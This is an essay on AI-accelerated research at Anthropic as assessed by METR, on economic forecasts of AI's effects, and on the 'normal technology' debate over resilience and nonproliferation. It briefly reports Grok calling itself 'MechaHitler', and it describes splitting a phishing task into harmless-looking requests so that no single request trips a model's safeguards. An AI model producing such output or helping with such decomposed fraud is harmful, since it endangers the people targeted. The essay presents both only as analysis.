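In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgment more than they should. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to fit the evidence together.

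Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That would add to the risks METR is worried about. This is a reasonable argument, but the redactions prevent the public from checking a finding that could justify very costly policies. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Until someone else can examine the evidence, I would trust the direction of METR's finding more than its size.

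METR has some independence from AI companies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although they give it free usage and access to their models. In May, it also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and it did not account for the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI had fully automated it. METR now says that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration.

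Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, and METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. New models have kept coming in above the earlier estimates, but this doesn't show that research sped up by that much within a few weeks, because each figure describes the trend over a longer period.

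A few days before METR's report came out, Anthropic amended the filing for its planned public share sale to say that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional. That definition is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its models. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the assessment and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. Companies have a legal reason to disclose risks before selling shares. But investors may see faster research as a reason to buy, so the disclosure could also benefit Anthropic.

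### Can the speedup continue?

METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

The most obvious limit on this acceleration is the cost of computing. Training compute did not grow faster than before, but Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that companies also need computing power to run the models that do the research, and that they have increased this enormously. METR's statement that most of the acceleration comes from AI is therefore compatible with the view that it comes from spending, because companies pay for the computing the AI uses. How long the acceleration can continue depends on how much more computing power they can buy.

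OpenAI's hundredfold increase can't happen again in the same form, because a share that grew a hundredfold must have started at 1 percent or less and can't exceed 100 percent. Much of the growth from now on will have to come from a larger total. Using agents is also becoming expensive. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at customer prices, 62 percent more than in September. That comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000 a day, or almost $6 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but research on this scale is not a cheap substitute for hiring people.

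Another limit is that AI may help with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use half of the total computing power. If AI improves one of them until it needs almost none, total efficiency at most doubles. Some algorithms also have a maximum efficiency. Code that already gets 50 percent of the possible performance out of a chip can only become twice as efficient. Progress could therefore come in spurts, speeding up where AI can easily check its own work and slowing down once only other kinds of problems remain.

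Better algorithms may also need bigger computers. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. If most progress is like this, a company that automated all its research but couldn't get more chips would discover algorithms it couldn't fully use. Experiments also need chips. In 2024, only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs, and experiments used most of the rest. Economists have tried to measure how easily researchers, whether human or AI, can make up for a lack of experiments, but their results are inconclusive.

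A second feedback loop might relax these limits. More capable models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which lead to more capable models. This loop is slower because factories, power stations and data centres take years to build. Local opposition can also block construction, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

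Computing costs and hard-to-check work therefore seem more likely than a sudden shortage of ideas to slow the acceleration. But neither gives much reason to expect a slowdown within the next year, because companies have already arranged to get most of the chips and money they will use in that time.

### Weak and strong recursion

Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input in making better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make more iron, or railways carried the materials for building more railways. In strong recursion, a technology can plan and build its successor on its own, which he says has never happened. He considers METR's report good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion, because people at Anthropic probably still specify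 the tasks on which its models are improving so fast.

The available evidence mostly supports him. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Naam notes that Anthropic's published figures show Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90 percent of the company's AI research and development, but put no tasks in the fully autonomous category. Models working without help succeeded only 86 percent of the time even on OpenAI's research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes.

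AI may, however, come to match human judgment about what to work on. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Making a research decision from a record of past work is easier than directing a laboratory for a year, but doubters have often said AI lacks this kind of skill.

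Ball's distinction concerns who directs the research, whereas the threshold for runaway growth concerns how much each improvement speeds up the next. If AI made human researchers productive enough, progress could be self-sustaining while people still made all the important decisions. Finding only weak recursion therefore does not rule out very rapid progress. Conversely, AI could build its successors alone but improve them more slowly each time, if good ideas became too hard to find.

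Ball accepts much of this. He thinks weak recursion could produce faster progress over the coming year than any seen so far, and could make the most capable systems considerably more dangerous. He supports independent evaluators inside AI companies and laws to keep people in control of AI development. But he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because developers use the same methods to make their systems safer and monitor them. His argument is more convincing against a general ban than against a limit on how fast companies develop AI, since a limit would still allow most of those uses.

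### How forecasts have moved

Many forecasters did not expect a speedup of this size so soon. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave it 8 percent. METR's estimate for Anthropic is closer to a doubling and measures something different, but METR considers a tripling plausible, and 2029 is still three years away. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

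Most dates now given for automated AI research are within a few years. In February 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa used a simplified version of a model from AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, to estimate that AI would be doing 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. In May Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. After METR's assessment came out, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

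Todd's date is about four years earlier than Kwa's, but the two forecasters used different methods. Kwa modelled the whole process, while Todd extended a short trend from a single company. Extending a short trend is risky here because the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first. Many of the people who have moved furthest towards early dates already thought that superintelligence was close.

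Mowshowitz thinks that METR's finding puts reality several months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, while Naam thinks reality is far behind it. *AI 2027* predicted that the best models of July 2026 would have an 80% horizon of about 11 hours, but Naam's figure for OpenAI's research tasks is about a quarter of an hour. Mowshowitz is looking at how much faster a company's staff work with AI, and Naam at how long AI can work without them. Fully automated research would require AI to work alone for much longer than it can now. Even if that happened by the end of 2027, the loop could still be below the threshold, and progress would then be very fast only for as long as companies could keep adding chips.

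## How large is AI's economic effect, and how large could it become?

Faster AI research will transform the economy only if the resulting systems take over much of today's paid work. Economists' estimates of the effect range from about 1 percent of extra output over a decade to growth that accelerates without limit. Most of these estimates come from similar models and differ mainly in how many tasks the economists expect AI to do, and how soon.

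### How Acemoglu reaches 0.66 percent

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that AI will raise American total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years.

He uses a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5% of all costs in the economy, and software makes it 20% cheaper. Total costs fall by 5% × 20% = 1%, so the same labour and capital can produce about 1% more. Under Hulten's theorem, this multiplication gives the gain for the whole economy if markets are competitive and the change is small. Labour and capital will also move between tasks as prices change, but in an efficient economy these small shifts add almost nothing to output, because the labour and capital were already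 about as productive where they were.

For AI, the gain in TFP is therefore the share of GDP in the tasks that AI affects, times the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu took the numbers from other researchers' studies:

- **Exposed tasks: 20 percent.** Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate about 19,000 job tasks by how much of the work AI could do. Acemoglu kept the tasks where AI could affect more than half of the activities, grouped them into occupations and weighted these by wages.
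- **Profitable to automate within ten years: 23 percent of those.** This figure comes from a study of computer vision. For the other 77 percent, AI would cost more than it saved.
- **Saving on labour: 27 percent.** With ChatGPT, people in one experiment finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster. At a customer service company, staff with an AI tool resolved enquiries 14 percent faster. Acemoglu took the average.
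- **Labour's share of costs: 53.5 percent** in the industries that do these tasks.

The first two numbers mean that AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks, and the last two mean that it cuts their total cost by 14.4 percent. Together they give

$$0.20\times0.23\times0.27\times0.535\approx0.0066$$

GDP rises by more than TFP because companies also invest more when they become more productive. If the capital stock grows in line with output, GDP is 1.16 percent higher. With a stronger investment response, the increase could reach 1.56 percent.

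Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent is probably too high. The experiments used tasks with a clear measure of success, which AI can learn easily, but tasks like advising a client or diagnosing a patient are hard for AI to learn because they lack such a measure. He classes about 27 percent of the exposed work as hard and assumes that AI saves only a quarter as much on it, which lowers the estimate to 0.53 percent.

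### Which input matters most?

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got 6.8 percent, ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs. Swapping them one at a time gives the following results:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
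| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | | | 6.8% |

Most of the difference comes from the first two rows, which raise the share of tasks that AI affects from 4.6 to 30 percent. How much AI saves on each task matters less. If AI did Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks with no human labour, TFP would still rise by only 2.5 percent. If it did the full 20 percent that way, TFP would rise by 10.7 percent, or about 1 percent a year. Anything like a new industrial revolution would require AI to do work that Acemoglu assumes it can't do.

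Acemoglu's weakest input is the 23 percent figure, which comes from computer vision. A computer-vision system usually needs cameras and a model fitted to each workplace, whereas a company can rent a language model and use it for hundreds of tasks. He acknowledges that applying the figure to all AI is "not an innocuous step", and says he had no other source.

### What the calculation leaves out

The most serious objection is that Acemoglu holds AI's abilities roughly fixed. The ratings he uses to identify exposed tasks date from GPT-4, and the only improvement they allow for is software that developers might build on such models. The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5. Since then, the longest tasks that the best models can finish have grown from a few minutes of skilled human work to about a week. Acemoglu did test a case in which computer vision became 10 percent cheaper every year, and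 the TFP gain rose only to 0.9 percent. But that test leaves out the new tasks that more capable systems could do.

The formula also counts only savings on existing work, so it misses new products, such as a drug that nobody could have discovered before. Acemoglu accepts that useful new tasks could raise productivity by more than the savings do, but he leaves them out, partly because he doesn't think AI developers are trying to create them. He leaves out faster science because he considers large advances unlikely within ten years. That judgment was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper for the Federal Reserve, that AI already appears to be speeding up research directly. Their examples include protein research and the apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous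 open questions in mathematics.

Other omissions make his estimate too high. He ignores the slow, expensive work of reorganising a company around a new technology. He also warns that some of the new activity could be harmful. In one study, college students would pay an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but also $19 a month to get everyone they knew off the apps. From this he estimates, very speculatively, that AI could raise GDP by 2 percent and leave people 0.72 percent worse off.

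Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast. In June 2026 he predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.55 percent and that companies would profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He calls the 5 percent "no more than a guesstimate" in Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. According to Inc. Russia's summary of his recent essay, he concedes that models improved faster than he expected. He keeps the forecast because there are still few applications that companies can easily adopt and that change how they produce things.

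This defence is reasonable, since his estimate depends on what companies hand over to AI, not on what AI can do in a test. But he also told Lichtenberg that very large gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and he doubts that AGI is near. His low estimate therefore depends on a forecast about technology, which an economist has no special advantage in making.

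Acemoglu also told CBS in October that unemployment could triple within ten years if governments do nothing, as reported in Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen*. That is hard to reconcile with his own estimate. American unemployment is a little under 5 percent, so tripling it would put roughly another 9 percent of the workforce out of work. Automating 5 percent of tasks couldn't cause that even if all the saved hours became lost jobs and nobody found a new one. Presumably he takes seriously the possibility that AI will do much more than he predicts.

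### If machines could do all the work

Adding machines to an economy normally brings diminishing returns, because each machine has fewer people to work with. If labour earns 60 percent of income, doubling the capital stock raises output by only about 32 percent ($2^{0.4}\approx1.32$). But if machines could do every task, the number of workers would no longer limit growth. Doubling the number of machines would double output, and the extra output could pay for more machines.

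In the simplest model of such an economy, the growth rate is

$$g=sA-\delta$$

where $s$ is the share of output that people invest, $A$ is the output that a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and $\delta$ is the rate at which machines wear out. A dollar of capital now yields about 29 cents of output a year and loses about 5 percent of its value. If people invested a quarter of output, the economy would grow at $0.25\times0.29-0.05$, or about 2 percent a year, which is no faster than today. If machines were also five times as productive for their cost, growth would be about 31 percent. So even full automation produces fast growth only if the machines are cheap and productive enough.

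Growth becomes explosive if machines also do the research that raises $A$. A larger economy can then build more machines, which find improvements faster and so raise the growth rate. As with AI research, this happens only if improvements don't become harder to find too quickly. Acemoglu's model includes an explosive case, but he has to assume that machines are not productive enough to reach it, because otherwise output could become infinite.

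Acemoglu cites a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh that forecasts growth with a model of this kind. In the paper's baseline, GDP doubles in ten years, or about 7 percent growth a year. In its more aggressive scenario, GDP quadruples in the same period, or about 15 percent a year.

### Why a few hard tasks can hold everything back

A weak link is a task that is essential to production and that machines still do badly. For example, a clinic with instant, free diagnosis still can't treat more patients than its surgeons have time to operate on. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a growth model on this idea.

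Suppose machines do a share $s$ of all work for nothing, and the people who used to do it move to the remaining tasks. Output is then multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is zero, tasks can't replace each other. The formula leaves out the cost of the machines and any growth from building more of them.

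| Share of work that machines do for nothing | Output multiplied by ($\sigma=0$) | Output multiplied by ($\sigma=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

A machine that did 2 percent of the work perfectly would make the economy only 2 to 4 percent richer. The largest gains come when only a few tasks remain to be automated. But AI's effects could still be large despite weak links. Even in the stricter column, automating half of all work over ten years would double output, or increase it by about 7 percent a year.

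The result also depends heavily on $\sigma$, which economists don't know well. The usual value of 0.5 comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. At 1 or above, no single task could cap output. Jones and Tonetti assume a value below 0.5, which makes the weak links limit output more.

Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) finds that the productivity of machines at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. It attributes about half of past economic growth to automation. Yet growth has not exploded so far.

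Their projections vary widely with the speed of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites one in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become noticeable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, technology everywhere improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30 percent a year by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. An economist can therefore fully accept weak links and still expect a transformed economy, if the tasks that are hard to automate now are automated soon.

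### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones and Korinek also worked with other economists on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), which extends Acemoglu's approach with larger inputs and a model of how workers move between jobs. They don't say how likely each scenario is. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of a company that profits if people expect AI to have large effects. The unemployment figures below come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

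| Scenario | Share of tasks AI does in 2030 | TFP gain | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 0.7% | +1.6% | Almost unchanged |
| Substantial | 12% | 3.1% | +8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 30% | 13.4% | +32% | Nearly 12% |

GDP rises much more than TFP because automation draws in a lot of capital. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows 15 percent a year in 2030, and labour's share of income has fallen from 60 to 45 percent. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares the modest scenario to the internet and calls the substantial one bigger than the internet or the railroad. Only the extreme scenario clearly resembles transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it.

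Faster research adds little to AI's economic effect, even in the extreme scenario. Research spending in that scenario is about 32 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher, because discoveries take decades to accumulate and become harder to make. Korinek and colleagues say this contribution is probably a lower bound, because they take AI's progress as given and leave out important ways in which faster research could lead to more automation. The small figure is not evidence against the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

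They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply something close to the substantial scenario. Specialists do not expect much larger effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) compares forecasts from economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5 percent, against about 2 percent in standard medium-run forecasts. People who work at AI companies can evidently expect substantial progress by 2030 without expecting explosive economic growth.

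### Spending on AI and gains from it

Much of AI's visible effect on the economy so far has come from building it. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody later finds a good use for it, but it raises productivity only if the economy then gets more output from the same labour and capital.

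The spending can also make other things more expensive. Carollo and colleagues find that the data-centre boom has raised the price of inputs such as memory chips. Software prices have risen too, and together these increases pushed up headline inflation.

Sales are better evidence than construction, because customers must think AI is worth the price. OpenAI's annualized revenue, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relies on a single source. If both figures are roughly right, very few companies have ever grown this fast. But this revenue is a cost to customers, and AI raises productivity only if they get more out of it than they put in.

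### Are companies and workers seeing an effect?

AI use is rising, but most American firms still don't report using it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. If that pace continued, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. The Census figures include small firms and count light use.

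Large companies are further along. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet over the same year, the share of all respondents who reported that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

Software development offers a clue as to why. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. MIT Sloan described the results in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A 30 percent rise in releases is what one would expect if AI made coding 2.8 times as fast, coding was about 36 percent of the work behind a release, and the rest took as long as before. The lack of a matching rise in downloads is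 worse news, because it suggests that many of the extra releases found few users.

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which updates a 2025 study of records from the payroll company ADP, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. It isn't clear from this gap how much AI contributed, since technology companies also cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Total employment could also be unchanged if young people found work elsewhere. Carollo and colleagues likewise found some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, but only small and mixed effects on the labour market as a whole.

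### The dispute over "zero financial payoff"

In October 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. His evidence, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, is that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising at the seven largest technology companies in the S&P 500 share index but are flat across the other 493 companies. Slok also sees no lift from AI in the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity (TFP), which adjusts for how intensively companies are using their workers and equipment.

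"Zero" is too strong, because a flat average can hide companies that gained and others that lost, and more than a third of McKinsey's respondents reported some effect on profit. Margins are also a poor measure of productivity. If every accounting firm uses AI to work faster, competition may force them all to cut their prices, and then their clients get the benefit. Those gains should still show up in TFP, so Slok's evidence on TFP is stronger than his evidence on margins. Carollo and colleagues similarly conclude from their own review that American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.

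Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, agrees that the gains have yet to arrive, but he expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits, even though its boost to growth will peak in late 2026 or early 2027. He also estimates that rising AI share prices made people feel richer and added 0.4 percentage points to the growth of consumer spending over the past year. This support could disappear if share prices fell, regardless of how useful AI turned out to be.

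Hatzius expects some of AI's productivity gains to come through lost jobs. Among American industries outside manufacturing, employment is now growing more slowly in those where more firms use AI. This is only a correlation, but it is one of the first signs of an effect beyond the technology industry. If he is right, the productivity gains and the harm to workers may appear at about the same time.

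### Do weak effects now mean weak effects later?

Small effects in 2026 count against the boldest early predictions. In 2023, Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years. If that decade started in 2023, AI added very little in the first three years and would have to add about 2.1 points a year in the remaining seven to match the prediction.

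The statistics are much less informative about what happens next. Korinek and colleagues point out that effects would be muted both in a modest scenario and at the very beginning of an extreme one. In their model, almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. If, for example, AI added 0.1 percentage points to growth this year and its contribution doubled every year, ordinary fluctuations would hide it for two or three years, but it would reach 1.6 points in the fifth. Data from 2028 will therefore make it far easier to tell the scenarios apart than current data do. GDP also leaves out most of the value people get from using AI at home, so some benefits may never appear in the figures.

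Growth figures are an even worse guide to AI's dangers. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may slow AI's benefits and speed up its risks. Growth takes off only after almost every link in the economy is automated, but an attacker has to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system or a virology lab.

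## If AI spreads like earlier technologies, is a large effort still needed?

If AI changes the economy slowly, people and governments may have time to adapt without drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology", made the fullest case for this in an essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they compare AI to electricity and expect its large effects to take decades. They think people can keep it under control in that time without drastic intervention or a technical breakthrough.

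Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread the way earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they think people should govern it in much the same way. The word misleads many readers. Mounk objected in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that anything on the scale of electricity seems pretty abnormal, even if it takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor count as doubters because they expect AI's effects to be gradual, though not small.

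### Why it could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as coding agents. In adoption, a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, along with the changes in firms, habits and laws that it requires. In a July lecture to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that these wider changes take decades and had not really started even in software engineering.

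Faster AI research shortens only the development stage. Suppose a new kind of model takes two years to develop, and firms then need twenty years to reorganise around it. Developing the model in one year would bring the full benefit forward from year 22 to year 21.

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. In early factories, one large steam engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. At first, owners replaced the engine with electric power, left the rest of the factory alone and gained little. The economic historian Paul David found that the benefits took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity statistics. They came when factories began to power each machine separately and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Owners also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained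 them. Narayanan expects AI agents sold as "drop-in replacements" for workers to disappoint for the same reason.

Safety concerns slow diffusion further. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. This was a good sign of sepsis in old records, but hospitals need the warning before a doctor has noticed the problem. Errors like this are hard to spot in a complex model, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such errors help explain why courts, insurers and welfare agencies mostly still use simple statistical formulas to make predictions about people.

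A lot of useful knowledge is also tacit, which means people have it but nobody has written it down. An AI system may have to learn how each organisation works by being used there, and its mistakes can do serious damage. *Lab vs. Life* compares Waymo's self-driving cars, which took about twenty years to develop, with the chess program AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it could lose millions of games without hurting anyone, and it became better than any human player in three hours.

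Scott Alexander disputes this limit in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*. He argues that because teenagers learn to drive within months, the slow progress of self-driving cars may only show that today's AI needs too many examples. The comparison leaves out the many years a teenager has already spent watching how people and objects move. But Alexander is right that better learning methods could shorten this stage, though they would do less to speed up changes in the law.

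Reliability is another obstacle. An agent that succeeds at 70 percent of tasks might always succeed at the same 70 percent, so a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail any task 30 percent of the time, so it would complete a job of ten such tasks without a mistake only about 3 percent of the time. Most benchmarks give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured how consistent agents are, how well they handle small changes in the environment, how well they judge their own success, and how much damage they do when they fail. Over about two years, accuracy rose steeply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

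Even reliable agents may speed up a whole job less than the part they automate. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. Cheaper software might also create enough demand to keep all software engineers employed. In his lecture, he gives translators as an extreme case, because their employment has stayed roughly stable although machine translation came close to human quality almost a decade ago. But his 2025 essay with Kapoor listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, which weakens the example.

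### Is AI spreading faster than earlier tools?

Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT on a phone and ask whether a treatment plan has any obvious problems. He cites surveys in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Bold developers can also impose their choices on everyone else. In July 2025, after an update, the chatbot Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI called itself "MechaHitler". The company took it down for a while, but millions of people kept using Grok afterwards.

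Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but its release doesn't show how much they use it or for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on a given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but many used it for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

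These figures are hard to reconcile with the 76 percent that Alexander cites, probably because the surveys define use differently. Having ever asked ChatGPT about a patient is different from doing so as part of the job. The share of work hours that involve AI is a better measure. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours involved it. That survey's estimate of the gain in labour productivity is 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which amounts to assuming that AI makes those hours 25 percent more productive.

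On the other hand, some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence now looks weaker. They noted in their guide that ChatGPT took only two months to reach 100 million users but about another year to reach 200 million, which suggested that its rapid growth was largely over. Almost a billion people now use AI, although most American firms still don't report using it. So far, people have taken up AI much faster than organisations have.

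Agents might narrow this gap, because they can do some of the work of adoption. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an agent can read old manuals, connect incompatible software and write training material for staff. Alexander expects advanced AI to help with bureaucratic obstacles as well. This is still mostly a prediction.

### Resilience or nonproliferation?

Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls on chips, licences for building large models or a ban on publishing weights. They appeal to people who expect superintelligence, because a government can watch a handful of developers more easily than thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, these policies would make it more dangerous.

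With fewer developers, more of the economy would depend on the same few models, and anyone who found a flaw in a model could exploit it in every product that used that model. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Safety that depends on keeping AI scarce can also fail suddenly if someone steals or leaks a model's weights. And if only a few companies have full access to the best models, only their employees can study those models closely enough to make them safer.

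Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments could enforce nonproliferation. In May 2026, they argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that nuclear controls work at all only because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, they wrote, and rival states can match the best models within months.

That understates the importance of chips. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, and it is hard to hide a data centre that uses as much power as a city. But controls on chips weaken with time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Such controls can delay the spread of AI by a few years at most, and whether they are worth having depends on what people do in that time.

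Safeguards inside a model can also fail because the model doesn't know how its output will be used. Someone who wants to steal an employee's password might ask a model to summarise the person's public posts and then to write a friendly email. Both requests are harmless in themselves, and the model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be where attacks arrive, such as spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. They would treat misaligned AI in much the same way, by securing critical systems and limiting what any AI system can access.

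They call this approach resilience. It prepares society to absorb harm from AI instead of restricting who may build it, and it requires action before anything goes wrong. Their measures fall into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Would it help even if superintelligence were near? |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Yes |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Yes |
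| Direct defences | Early warning systems, incentives for defenders to use AI, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Yes |
| Spreading access and control | Open model releases, more competition, several regulators instead of one | It might make superintelligence harder to control |

People who disagree about whether superintelligence is coming can still agree to start on the first three groups. The fourth is much riskier. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But changing course would only affect later releases, because published weights stay public.

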